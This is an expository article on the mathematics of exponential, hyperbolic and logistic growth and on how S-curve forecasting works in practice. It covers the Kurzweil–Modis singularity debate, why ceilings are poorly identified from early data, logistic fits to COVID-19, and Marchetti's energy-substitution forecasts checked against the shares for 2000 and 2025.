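# Logistic and S-curve readings of accelerating technological change

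## Exponential, faster-than-exponential and logistic growth

Many measures of technological activity, such as the number of transistors on a chip and the barrels of oil pumped, have risen steeply for decades. Some forecasters expect the acceleration to continue, while others see the lower half of an S-curve that will eventually flatten. Both readings can fit the same data while the curve is still steep.

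The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of continued acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology grows exponentially or faster because each generation of tools helps people build the next. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Other writers have fitted formulas to the long record of change that reach infinity within a few decades.

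Two physicists did most to develop the S-shaped reading. Cesare Marchetti (1927–2023) joined the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria in 1974. According to IIASA's *In Memory of Cesare Marchetti 1927-2023* (2023), he looked for "growth to limits" in energy use, transport, revolutions and the output of artists and composers. Theodore Modis left particle physics for business forecasting and used the same method to argue against Kurzweil. A section heading in his *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) reads "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves."

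### Three growth equations

Let y be the size of something and y' the amount it grows per unit of time. The ratio y'/y is the relative growth rate, as in "5% a year". The three kinds of growth differ in whether and how this rate changes.

Exponential growth follows y' = ky, where k is the constant relative growth rate. The solution is y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting size. The doubling time is also constant, at about 14 years for growth of 5% a year.

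The simplest equation for faster-than-exponential growth is y' = ky². The relative growth rate is ky, so it rises in proportion to y. The solution, y = y₀/(1 − ky₀t), is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(ky₀). Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity* gives population as an example of faster-than-exponential growth. Not all such growth is hyperbolic. Kurzweil's "double" exponential has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, but it stays finite at every date. Kurzweil acknowledges this and describes his Singularity as a period of change too fast for unaided people to follow, with no mathematical infinity.

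Logistic growth follows y' = ky(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling. In Modis's words-only version, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, call the bracket the damping term. When y is small beside L the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly that of exponential growth. As y nears L the bracket shrinks towards zero. The solution is

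y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the inflection point, the moment when y reaches half the ceiling. Plotted against time, y' forms a symmetrical bell. It climbs to a maximum of kL/4 at t₀ and then falls away as it rose.

In the table, all three series start at 1 with k = 0.05 a year, and the logistic has a ceiling of 10. The last column contains the straight-line transform, explained below.

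| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic | Relative growth rate of the logistic | ln(F/(1 − F)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5% | −2.20 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 4.2% | −1.70 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4.00 | 1.90 | 4.0% | −1.45 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.32 | 3.8% | −1.20 |
| 40 | 7.39 | – | 4.51 | 2.7% | −0.20 |
| 60 | 20.1 | – | 6.91 | 1.5% | 0.80 |
| 80 | 54.6 | – | 8.58 | 0.7% | 1.80 |
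| 100 | 148 | – | 9.43 | 0.3% | 2.80 |

After ten years the three series are still close together. The hyperbolic series doubles in those ten years, again in the next five, and again in the two and a half after that. It has no value beyond year 20. The logistic series reaches half its ceiling in year 44, when it grows by 0.125, compared with 0.045 at the start and 0.027 in year 100.

The logistic's percentage growth falls throughout, but the amount added each year rises for the first 44 years. The statement "growth is slowing" can therefore be true of the percentage but not the amount, and forecasters do not always say which they mean.

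### The straight-line transform and Verhulst

An S-curve is hard to judge by eye, so analysts divide y by the ceiling to get F, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, and plot ln(F/(1 − F)) instead of y. For a logistic curve, this quantity equals k(t − t₀), a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at the inflection point. In the table, it rises by exactly 1 every 20 years. The statistician Joseph Berkson named the expression the "logit" in 1944. Technology forecasters usually call it the Fisher–Pry transform, after J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry, who used it in 1971 to describe how one technology replaces another. Marchetti plotted the transform by hand on logarithmic paper.

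The analyst needs a value for L before plotting any transformed points. For a market share, L can be set at 100%, since no share can exceed that. For a quantity such as barrels or people, the analyst has to choose the ceiling, and IIASA recalls that Marchetti simply looked at the series and decided on a number. A wrong ceiling bends the line gradually. If an analyst had assumed a ceiling of 20 for the logistic in the table, the steps over successive 20-year periods would have been 0.91, 0.80, 0.59 and 0.35 instead of 1 each time, and with a little noise in the data the first two would look equal.

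The logistic curve is much older than its use in technology forecasting. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, traces it to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst. His teacher, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet, knew that extending exponential population growth far enough leads to impossible numbers, and asked him to look into the problem. Verhulst subtracted a term for growing resistance from the exponential equation and tried several forms of that term. A quadratic term gave the logistic. He published the idea in 1838 and named the curve in 1845 without explaining the name. Few people took it up, and in 1920 the American biologist Raymond Pearl and his colleague Lowell Reed arrived at the same equation without knowing of Verhulst's work.

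Verhulst also made the first logistic forecasts. He ran his curve through the Belgian population figures for 1815, 1830 and 1845 and got a maximum population of 6.6 million. The same method gave 40 million for France. When Cramer wrote, Belgium had 10.2 million inhabitants and France 58.7 million. Cramer calls the method hazardous with only twenty or thirty years of data. In 1847 Verhulst changed the resistance term and got 9.5 million for Belgium, which is much closer but still too low.

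### What a single logistic cannot match

Early on, a logistic and an exponential are nearly the same curve. When a logistic has reached a fraction F of its ceiling, the exponential it matched in the distant past exceeds it by the proportion F/(1 − F). Modis tabulates this gap as 11% when the logistic is at 10% of its ceiling, 15% at 13%, and 100% at 50%. He takes a 15% gap as the point beyond which nobody could confuse the two curves. Below that point, reading an exponential trend as an S-curve loses no accuracy.

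A single logistic can approximate an exponential trend but not one whose doubling times shrink, a distinction that writers on both sides often miss. The relative growth rate of a logistic is k(1 − y/L), which falls from the start because y is always rising. On a logarithmic vertical scale, an exponential is straight, a hyperbola bends upwards, and a logistic bends downwards along its whole length, whatever the values of k, L and t₀. The same limit applies to every sigmoid that Sandberg and colleagues define by a damping term, because that term, whatever its exact shape, can only fall as y grows.

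Much of the evidence for acceleration consists of shrinking doubling times, which a plain logistic cannot produce. Anyone who wants to read such a record as an S-curve therefore has to add something to the logistic, usually one of three things.

A series of successive S-curves can produce faster-than-exponential growth for a time. Suppose an old technology supplies 99 units and grows by 2% a year, while a new one supplies 1 unit and grows by 10%. The total grows by 2.08% a year. When the two supply equal amounts, the total grows by 6%, although neither technology has sped up. The total's growth rate can rise even while each technology's growth rate falls, as it must in a logistic, provided that the faster-growing technology's share of the total rises quickly enough. The main example is computing power, which Kurzweil and Modis both describe as a chain of S-curves. Kurzweil expects the chain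 to continue as an exponential, while Modis expects it to trace a larger S. A more modest version adds a constant, called a "pedestal", beneath a single logistic, as though an earlier S-curve had already levelled off there. Modis uses one in his fit to twentieth-century world population. With a pedestal, the relative growth rate can rise for a while, because at first the pedestal makes up nearly all of the total.

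A damped hyperbola is S-shaped in the broad sense without being logistic. The simplest is y' = ky²(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling. Its relative growth rate rises until y reaches half the ceiling and then declines. Its inflection point is at two-thirds of the ceiling, later than a logistic's. World population is the standard example, since it grew roughly hyperbolically until the 1960s and then left that path. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* uses the population record as a reason to expect that the rate of change in general, which also looks hyperbolic, will leave its trend too.

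Changing the horizontal axis can turn a hyperbola into an exponential. In the table, the hyperbolic series doubles after 10 years, then after 5, then after 2.5. If those doublings are numbered 1, 2, 3 and size is plotted against the number instead of the date, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential, which the early part of a logistic can match. Modis does something similar with his list of turning points in the history of the universe, plotting the change each one brought against its place in the list. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the result can be read either as the first half of a logistic or as a run of events leading to a singularity. By contrast, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes Kurzweil's arrangement of such turning points on a calendar axis as a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity.

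These approaches are all legitimate, but each adds an assumption that needs its own support. Successive S-curves require an estimate of how many more there will be and how large. A damped hyperbola still needs a ceiling, and the milestone axis works only if the listed events are equally important. Marchetti's energy shares and Modis's curve for US oil avoid this problem because a single logistic was meant to describe the whole process in each case.

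### Three different claims

People who say that growth is an S-curve may mean that it must end some day, that it will end at a stated level, or that it has already passed its fastest point. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

Hardly anyone disputes that growth must end some day. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, and expects the limit to become an issue "within a couple of centuries". But knowing only that a limit exists helps very little in forecasting this century. If the ceiling in the table were 10,000 instead of 10, the inflection point would come in year 184 instead of year 44, and the curve would be nearly indistinguishable from an exponential until well after year 100.

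Predicting the level at which growth will end requires an estimate of the ceiling, L. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, tries to estimate it almost entirely from the shape of the curve. He starts from the "knee", the stage at which, according to Kurzweil, an exponential starts to look explosive. Modis argues that a process at its knee cannot have covered more than about 13% of the way to its ceiling, or people would already see it falling short of the exponential. He also argues that it must have covered at least about 10%, because a process further from completion could not seriously affect society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height is still vulnerable to rabbits. This leaves growth by a factor of 7 to 10, which Modis does not find alarming.

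The upper bound is sound if the process is logistic and 15% is a fair threshold for noticing the gap. The conclusion depends on the lower bound of 10%, which is based on the seedling analogy. The logistic equation doesn't link a technology's effect on society to the fraction of its final size it has reached. Modis's own account of computer chips is evidence against such a link. If transistors per processor doubled every two years for four decades, a 1990 processor had roughly one two-thousandth as many as a 2012 processor, yet computers had already changed office work by 1990. Without the lower bound, the remaining growth could be a factor of 7 or 7,000.

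The boldest claim is that growth has already passed its fastest point. Modis makes this claim about the pace of change as a whole, which he thinks peaked in the 1990s. A logistic grows fastest at half its ceiling, so setting the ceiling too low puts the peak too early. Verhulst's curve for the Belgian population is an example. *Why logistic (sigmoid) ogive and not autocatalytic curve?* gives the formula, which is the straight-line transform solved for time. With 4.25 million people in 1830 and a ceiling of 6.58 million, it puts the fastest growth in 1807, a generation before Verhulst published. A ceiling of at least 10.2 million, the population in Cramer's day, would have put the peak at 5.1 million or more, which Belgium had not yet reached in 1830.

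People can check a claimed peak fairly soon, unlike a claimed ceiling. If growth has passed its fastest point, the amount added each year should be shrinking now, whatever L turns out to be. The check is weaker where S-curves follow one another. Modis himself expects slow periods between curves, and in the middle of one, the yearly additions shrink whether or not a larger curve is about to begin.

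## What early data can reveal about a ceiling

Early data show how fast something is growing but reveal very little about where it will stop. The relative growth rate of a logistic, k(1 − y/L), plotted against size y, is a straight line that falls from k to zero at the ceiling L. An analyst who estimates L from early data therefore measures a short stretch at the left end of this line and extends it to zero.

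If the size is now 1, ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 give relative growth rates of 0.9k, 0.99k and 0.999k. Telling the last two apart requires measuring growth to better than 1%, and even that is not enough if k is unknown. A rate of 4.95% a year fits both k = 5% with a ceiling of 100 and k = 5.5% with a ceiling of 10. The analyst has to detect the fall in the rate as size increases. In the table, k is 5% a year in every row.

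| Ceiling | Relative growth rate at size 0.1 | Relative growth rate at size 1 | Years to grow from 0.1 to 1 | Size 100 years after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.95% | 4.5% | 48.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 4.995% | 4.95% | 46.2 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 4.9995% | 4.995% | 46.1 | 129 |

With a ceiling of 100, the tenfold rise takes about two months longer than with a ceiling of 1,000. A century later, the series with the higher ceiling is more than twice as large. A ceiling of 10 slows the rise by almost two years, but an analyst who took k to be 5.2% instead of 5% would not notice. Real measurements are much too rough to detect such differences. If each size figure is typically off by 5%, a growth rate calculated from two figures one doubling apart is off by about 10%.

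A change in the ceiling L can also be offset by a change in the inflection point t₀. While y is small, the logistic is almost equal to Le^(−kt₀) × e^(kt), so early data depend on L and t₀ only through the factor Le^(−kt₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early curve practically unchanged.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) tested the method on simulated logistic data with a true ceiling of 1. Given 16 noisy points from the stretch where the curve climbs to 12% of its ceiling, standard software failed to find a best fit. It failed again with points up to the halfway mark. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 95% they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. The test is hard on early data because the noise was as large at the start as at the end, and it swamped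 the first points. More data would not have solved the problem, though. A commenter on the post gave the software rough limits for each parameter and 10,000 early points. The growth rate then came out between 0.91 and 1.01 (the true value was 1), but the ceiling and the inflection point remained poorly determined.

### Curves that match until they bend

A logistic curve's ceiling is identifiable in principle, meaning that unlimited observations would reveal its value. The forum post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that three perfect measurements fix the whole curve, so on this account noise is the only obstacle. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a deeper obstacle is that nobody knows beforehand whether the process is logistic.

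Sandberg and colleagues base their argument on the damping term, H, which falls from 1 at size zero to 0 at the ceiling. In a logistic it falls in a straight line, but in other S-curves it can fall in almost any way. Early data reveal H only for the sizes observed so far, which don't include the size where it reaches zero. An analyst who fits a logistic extends H in a straight line and gets a definite ceiling, but the straight line is the analyst's assumption. They call the result "spurious certainty".

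The paper's clearest example is a family of curves in which H stays at exactly 1 until half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line to zero. Every curve in the family is a pure exponential up to that point. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the first of them reaches 0.5, and even perfect measurements before then could not tell them apart. Growth in this family is fastest at half the ceiling, where the damping starts, so someone watching the percentage growth rate for signs of a slowdown would see none before growth peaks.

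Even data that run up to the inflection point do not determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues plot four curves that share the same path up to an inflection point at size 0.5 and then differ in how steeply H falls. The slopes they chose give ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. The first half of a curve determines the second only if the curve is symmetric, as the logistic is.

Damping could realistically change sharply when the people who adopt a technology first differ from those who adopt it later. Data from enthusiasts may be useless for predicting how everyone else will behave. To illustrate this, Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the epidemics, but the case counts matched for 18 days before diverging widely.

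Even the choice between two standard S-curves can greatly change the estimated ceiling. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), technology forecasters use the logistic and the Gompertz curve more than any other S-curves. On a Gompertz curve, y = L exp(−ae^(−bt)), the relative growth rate falls by the same amount with each doubling of size, whereas on a logistic it falls by the same amount with each added unit. Suppose something grows by 10% a year at size 1 and by 9% at size 2. A logistic that fits both observations exactly loses one percentage point per unit and has its ceiling at size 11, while a Gompertz curve that fits them exactly loses one point per doubling and has its ceiling ten doublings up, at size 1,024. At size 4, the logistic would give growth of 7% and the Gompertz curve 8%, so even after another doubling the analyst would need fairly precise data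 to choose between them.

The gap between the two curves' estimated ceilings narrows later but does not close. A logistic curve grows fastest at 50% of its ceiling and a Gompertz curve at 37%, so if growth is fastest today, the logistic ceiling is 2 times the present size and the Gompertz ceiling 2.7 times. Goodness of fit is a poor way to decide between the curves. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, whom Sandberg and colleagues quote, generated data from known S-curves and found that measures of fit alone could not reliably identify which curve had produced the data.

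### The bias towards low, early ceilings

Forecasts from early data tend to put the ceiling too low and the peak in growth too early, so their errors don't average out. Sandberg and colleagues simulated the spread of an infection from person to person and fitted a new logistic to the cumulative cases at each date. Until the true inflection point, at about time 20, each fit placed the inflection point near the date of the forecast, so a forecaster relying on these fits would have repeatedly concluded that growth was peaking.

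A logistic fit that places the fastest growth at the present implies a ceiling of twice the present size. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates drift towards this value. They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless growth is strongly damped at small sizes.

In his section on logistic forecasts in the review *Forecasting* (2020), Modis also warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows, whichever program is used. Larger errors in the data make this bias worse. He recommends running several fits that weight the data points differently and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that weights recent points most heavily. He leaves it to the forecaster to judge how far to go.

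Measurement error may be one reason why ceilings fitted to early data are often too low. In a logistic curve, the relative growth rate falls in a straight line as size increases, reaching zero at the ceiling. If the true ceiling is 100 and the data cover sizes from 0.1 to 1, the rate falls by only 0.9% over that range. If measurement error makes the fall look like 5%, the fitted ceiling is about 18. If a similar error in the other direction makes the rate appear to rise, no ceiling fits, and the analyst has nothing to publish. Most fits that do produce a ceiling therefore put it too low.

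The bias appeared even in a test with favourable assumptions. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic from five noisy points before its inflection point, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the procedure assumed a ceiling between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. The average estimate was still only 0.88. Supplying the true growth rate raised it to 1.04. A procedure that made no use of the data would have returned 1, the middle of the range, so the closer estimate does not show that the data revealed the ceiling.

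### Debecker and Modis's tables of uncertainty

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) tested how well logistic fits recover the original curve from noisy data. They generated artificial data along logistic curves, added random errors and fitted new logistics to the results. From some 35,000 fits, they drew up tables of the error to expect in the ceiling, the growth rate and the inflection point. The error depends on how much of the curve the data cover, how precise each point is and what level of confidence the forecaster wants.

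Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives 95% confidence for about the same conditions, but the original paper gives 90%.

The error grows quickly when the data cover less of the curve. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, reproduce a chart from the original study of fits to only the first 20% of a logistic. In these fits, a 10% lower growth rate can go with a ceiling twice as high. They concede that fits to early data "can often accommodate very different values for the final ceiling". The logistic school and its critics agree on this, but they disagree about whether a forecaster near the midpoint can rely on the 20% figure.

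The forecaster has to know how much of the curve the data cover, but that depends on the ceiling being estimated. Modis's condition is that the data cover about half of the *fitted* curve. But fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the present size, so data that cover a tenth of the true curve will often appear to cover half. In the simulated infection, a forecaster using the tables could have attached a 20% error to one wrong ceiling after another.

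The tables also apply only if the process is logistic and stays so. Every artificial data set came from a logistic, so the tables measure the effect of noise but not the effect of fitting the wrong kind of curve. The Gompertz ceiling of 1,024 would lie far outside any margin calculated around the logistic ceiling of 11. Modis recognises that the method requires a "species" that can multiply, competition for a limited resource, and "natural circumstances", by which he means events of the kinds that already occurred during the period the data cover. He also thinks that a good fit over a large part of the curve can justify the method by itself.

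Modis's forecasts for Microsoft show how much these judgments matter. A logistic fitted to the company's quarterly revenue implied that revenue would level off, while one fitted to cumulative revenue implied that quarterly revenue would peak and then decline. In 2007, Modis preferred the second forecast unless Microsoft changed so much that it became a different species. He thought its niche might well be half full, which would put the peak at about that time. Yearly revenue instead rose from about $51 billion in the 2007 financial year to about $282 billion in 2025, far faster than inflation. Cloud computing may have made Microsoft a different species, as Modis could reply, but an investor in 2007 could not have foreseen that change from a table of fitting errors.

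Some of Modis's other forecasts did better. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, even though he had corrected for the low-ceiling bias. B. Golden and P. Zantek published the error as evidence against the method, and Modis replied that 18% was within the expected margin. He is right about the margin, but one result within it is weak support for the tables.

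Modis treats logistic growth as a natural law, so he needs another explanation when a forecast fails. In an extract from his 1992 book reprinted in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), he writes that when a substitution departs from the model, the explanation must lie in how the forecaster used the model. If every failure is blamed on the forecaster, failed forecasts cannot be evidence against the logistic model.

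### The COVID-19 forecasts

The 2020 pandemic was an unusually quick test of logistic forecasting, because cumulative cases in an outbreak often follow an S-curve and the results arrived within months. S-curves fitted the first Chinese outbreaks well in hindsight, but forecasts made during outbreaks were much less successful.

Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, used data up to 27 March 2020 to forecast final case numbers in several countries, assuming that testing and social behaviour would not change. They knew that early fits were unreliable and looked to the completed Chinese outbreaks for a way to tell when a fit could be trusted. Sandberg and colleagues report that the paper's rule was to wait until cases exceeded a third of the ceiling, and note that its forecast ceilings were far too low. The rule has the same weakness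 as the condition in Debecker and Modis's tables, because someone who underestimates the ceiling will conclude too soon that cases have passed a third of it.

More elaborate statistics did not make the forecasts accurate. In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020) used a Richards curve, a more flexible form of the logistic, and drew on data from other countries to estimate the curve for the United States. They forecast a final total of 1,760,569 American cases, with the curve flattening in stages between 30 May and 15 October. The country eventually reported more than 100 million. Lee, Lei and Mallick had warned that early predictions of this kind are often "futile and misleading".

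Sandberg and colleagues found similar failures elsewhere. One data scientist's fit to American cases in April 2020 was excellent at first but then stopped matching the data. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 that combined a logistic curve with machine learning predicted a worldwide peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections, but by September 2021 the actual number was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues admit that they did not collect COVID-19 forecasts comprehensively, so their examples cannot give a failure rate, but most of the errors they found ran in one direction. They see the same pattern in decades of peak-oil forecasts.

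*On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) compared logistic fits made at different phases of the COVID-19 outbreak in the Chinese provinces. Fits to the first week were unstable and had wide confidence intervals. The intervals narrowed as growth slowed, and the paper concluded that predictions became reliable only at a mature stage of the epidemic.

The pandemic tested more than curve fitting, because governments imposed and lifted lockdowns, people changed their behaviour, and later waves followed the first. Some forecasts might have been closer if conditions had stayed the same. But the forecasters wanted to know how many people would actually fall ill, and a forecast that holds only under unchanged conditions does not predict that. Technology forecasts run for decades and have the same problem when prices, laws or competing inventions change.

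Debecker and Modis studied about 25 countries and regions whose first wave of COVID-19 was more than 95% complete by mid-May 2020. For each, they fitted one logistic to the cases up to the daily peak and another to the whole wave. They put the typical error of the early ceilings at 20%, with 90% confidence. The final ceilings were higher than the early ones. They attributed the excess to government measures, which had flattened the curve and prolonged the epidemic, and suggested that flattening had probably increased total infections.

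The early ceiling alone cannot support that conclusion. In three-quarters of the countries, daily cases peaked 8 to 19 days after the lockdown began, so the lockdown probably helped produce the peak used to calculate that ceiling. The ceiling is therefore a poor estimate of what would have happened without a lockdown. Fits that are biased low, or epidemics that decline more slowly than they rise, could also produce the excess.

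The paper also relied on the link between slow growth and high ceilings in the 1994 simulations, comparing it to physical trade-offs such as the one between power and efficiency in engines. But in the simulations, the link comes from the fitting. When noise makes the estimated growth rate too low, the fit compensates with a higher ceiling, even if every data set comes from the same curve. The link therefore gives no reason to think that slowing a real epidemic makes it larger.

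### Ceilings known from other evidence

If a process is logistic and its ceiling, L, is known from something other than the growth data, early data can determine the two remaining unknowns, the growth rate and the inflection point. For epidemics, the size of the population gives an upper limit, and theory can sometimes give a tighter one. In the simplest model, where people mix at random and each case initially infects R₀ others, infections start to decline once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected. That is half the population if R₀ is 2 and two-thirds if it is 3. Early in an outbreak of a new disease, though, R₀ is uncertain.

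Market shares have a firmer limit, 100%. A forecaster who uses 100% as the ceiling still has to assume that the new technology will completely replace the old ones and that the replacement will follow a logistic curve.

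## The world energy mix: Marchetti's substitution forecasts

In the 1970s, Cesare Marchetti applied the logistic method to market shares, treating wood, coal, oil and gas as technologies competing to supply the world's energy. His curves matched about a century of data. They implied that natural gas would supply half of the world's energy by about 2000 and that coal would fade away. Gas supplied about a quarter, and coal use reached a record in 2025.

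Marchetti intended the model in *Primary energy substitution models* (1977) for forecasting and for checking the goals of energy research. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) sets out the full method. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, Marchetti's colleague at IIASA, also wrote the software.

### Fisher and Pry's two-technology model

The method extends Fisher and Pry's 1971 model of one technology replacing another. Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, list its assumptions. Many technical advances are new ways of meeting an existing need, and the new way often replaces the old one completely. The relative growth rate of the new technology's share is proportional to the share that the old technology still holds. If F is the new technology's share, this last assumption gives

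F' = kF(1 − F)

which is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. The transform ln(F/(1 − F)) is then a straight line with slope k. Going from 1% of the market to 50% takes about 4.6/k years, or 46 years if k is 10% a year.

Fisher and Pry held that once the new technology had captured a few per cent of the market, k would stay the same until the old technology was gone. In their plots for steel, turpentine and paints, the points lie close to straight lines. If the claim holds, a forecaster can measure k early and calculate the rest of the substitution.

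### From two fuels to many

With two technologies, the old one's share is the mirror image of the new one's, so both follow logistic curves. With three or more this no longer works, because the shares must still add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic let one source at a time take whatever the others leave. Their procedure has four steps:

1. List the sources in the order in which they entered the market. For each one that is growing or declining steadily, fit a straight line to ln(F/(1 − F)).
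2. Find the oldest source whose share is still growing. Call it the saturating source and set its share at 100% minus all the others.
3. Follow the saturating source past its peak until its transformed share runs almost straight again. Extend that line as a logistic decline.
4. Give the remainder to the next-oldest source and repeat.

The curve counts as "almost straight", and the switch comes, when the ratio y''/y' is smallest. Here y is the transformed share, y' is the slope of its curve, and y'' is the rate at which that slope changes. The new straight line starts with the curve's height and slope at that moment. Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose this rule because it worked in several past substitutions, and they did not derive it from a theory of markets.

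Suppose wood, coal and oil are the only fuels. Wood starts with half the market and declines with a slope of −0.05 a year, while oil grows with a slope of 0.05 and reaches half the market in year 80. Coal has the rest of the market.

| Year | Wood | Oil | Coal | Slope of coal's transformed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 48% | 0.047 |
| 20 | 27% | 5% | 68% | 0.035 |
| 40 | 12% | 12% | 76% | 0 |
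| 60 | 5% | 27% | 68% | −0.035 |
| 80 | 2% | 50% | 48% | −0.047 |
| 100 | 1% | 73% | 26% | −0.049 |

Coal peaks in year 40, although nobody specified a peak. Its slope then approaches −0.05, because wood has almost gone and the market again has almost only two competing sources, coal and oil. If the modeller fixes coal's line in year 80, oil becomes the saturating source. If gas then enters and reaches 7% by year 120, oil's share that year is 80% instead of 87%, but coal's is 13% with or without gas.

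In this procedure, a declining source can never recover, and new sources cannot speed up its decline. The saturating source absorbs every error in the forecasts for the others. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that faster growth in nuclear power hardly affected the fuels already in decline, and called this "very refreshing, if unexpected". But this result follows from the procedure, and they list the same property among their assumptions.

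### The fit to a century of data

Marchetti and Nakicenovic examined about 300 cases, from whole countries to electricity utilities, and reported good fits throughout. They used world figures for wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear energy from 1860 to 1974. On the transformed scale, the world shares of the main fuels ran close to straight lines for decades, with similar slopes. A new source needed about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, which corresponds to a k of 4.6% a year.

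Their best evidence was an out-of-sample test. They fitted the curves only to data from 1900 to 1920 and extended them to about 1970, through a depression and a world war. The curves stayed close to the data, with the largest error, for gas, at about 7 percentage points after 50 years. Marchetti (1984), in *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets and the Chances for Natural Gas*, also showed the reverse test, in which curves fitted to data from after 1945 reproduced the data for the hundred years before the Second World War.

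These tests support the model, but they were easier than a real forecast. Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew the whole record when they designed the procedure, and they based its rules on a few of the cases they later fitted. An error of 7 points is also large for a fuel that supplied roughly a fifth of the world's energy in 1970. Coal's share kept falling between 1920 and 1970, so the test could not show what would happen to the forecasts if a declining fuel stopped declining.

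Marchetti and Nakicenovic set the slope for new sources partly by judgement. They observed that a new source often grows unusually fast on outside money until it has 2% or 3% of the market, then slows to its lasting rate. Gas sometimes kept up the early pace until it reached 10%. Nuclear energy had only about 2% in 1977, and they called its future slope the weakest point of their predictions. They used a nuclear share of 6% in 2000 as a cautious figure and 10% as a more optimistic one.

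### "A schedule, a will, and a clock"

Wars, depressions and price shocks seemed to have no lasting effect on the shares. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1978) gave the example of American coal, which fell far below its line during the Depression but was back on it by 1940. In the 1979 version of their report, they wrote that it was as though the energy system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

They also rejected the common view that scarcity or politics is the main cause of energy transitions. They ruled out scarcity because coal displaced wood, and oil displaced coal, while the older fuel was still plentiful, and politics because the substitutions ran smoothly for more than a century despite frequent changes in political mood. They doubted that even the oil price rises of 1973 would alter the long-run rates.

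By 1984 Marchetti was more emphatic. He compared society to a gas, in which individual molecules move freely but the whole obeys stable laws. He wrote that new energy sources advance "with the stately speed of glaciers", however much the state supports them. He had found no revival of a declining technology in any substitution he had analysed, and took this as an argument against a return of coal. He hoped that a better understanding of the mechanism would reduce "tampering" by politicians.

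France soon provided a counterexample. Marchetti and Nakicenovic calculated that the reactors under construction there would supply about 14% of the country's primary energy by 1981, but noted that historical rates implied much slower growth. The French government kept building, and by 1990 nuclear plants generated about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

Power stations, pipelines and vehicles last for decades, so the energy mix changes slowly whatever people decide. This explains the smooth change in energy shares more simply than an internal clock does. In *Energy at the Crossroads* (2006), the energy researcher Vaclav Smil argued that major energy transitions take many decades because of the infrastructure involved, but also that long-range energy forecasts are worthless. Inertia can make the energy mix fairly predictable over the next ten years without making it predictable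 over the next fifty.

### The forecasts for 2000 and 2025

*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared the shares Marchetti forecast for the end of the twentieth century with the actual shares. The comparison can be extended to 2025 by applying the model's rules. In this extension, coal and oil continue to decline at 4.6% a year, a rate typical of the system. Nuclear energy follows the line from 1% in 1970 through either 6% or 10% in 2000. "Solfus", Marchetti's name for a future source combining solar energy and nuclear fusion, starts at 1% in 2000 and grows at the same rate as nuclear energy. Gas takes the remainder. The resulting shares for 2025 are approximate.

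| Source | Model, about 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | Model, 2025, slow nuclear growth | Model, 2025, fast nuclear growth | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 3% | 3% | 28% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| Gas | 52% | 25% | 60% | 35% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 6–10% | about 6% | 23% | 45% | 5% |
| Solfus (actual: solar only) | 1% | under 1% | 4% | 7% | 2% |

The figures for 2025 come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The world used about 201 exajoules (EJ) of oil, 166 of coal and 151 of gas, out of a total of just over 600. The nuclear and solar shares are estimates based on the electricity each source generated.

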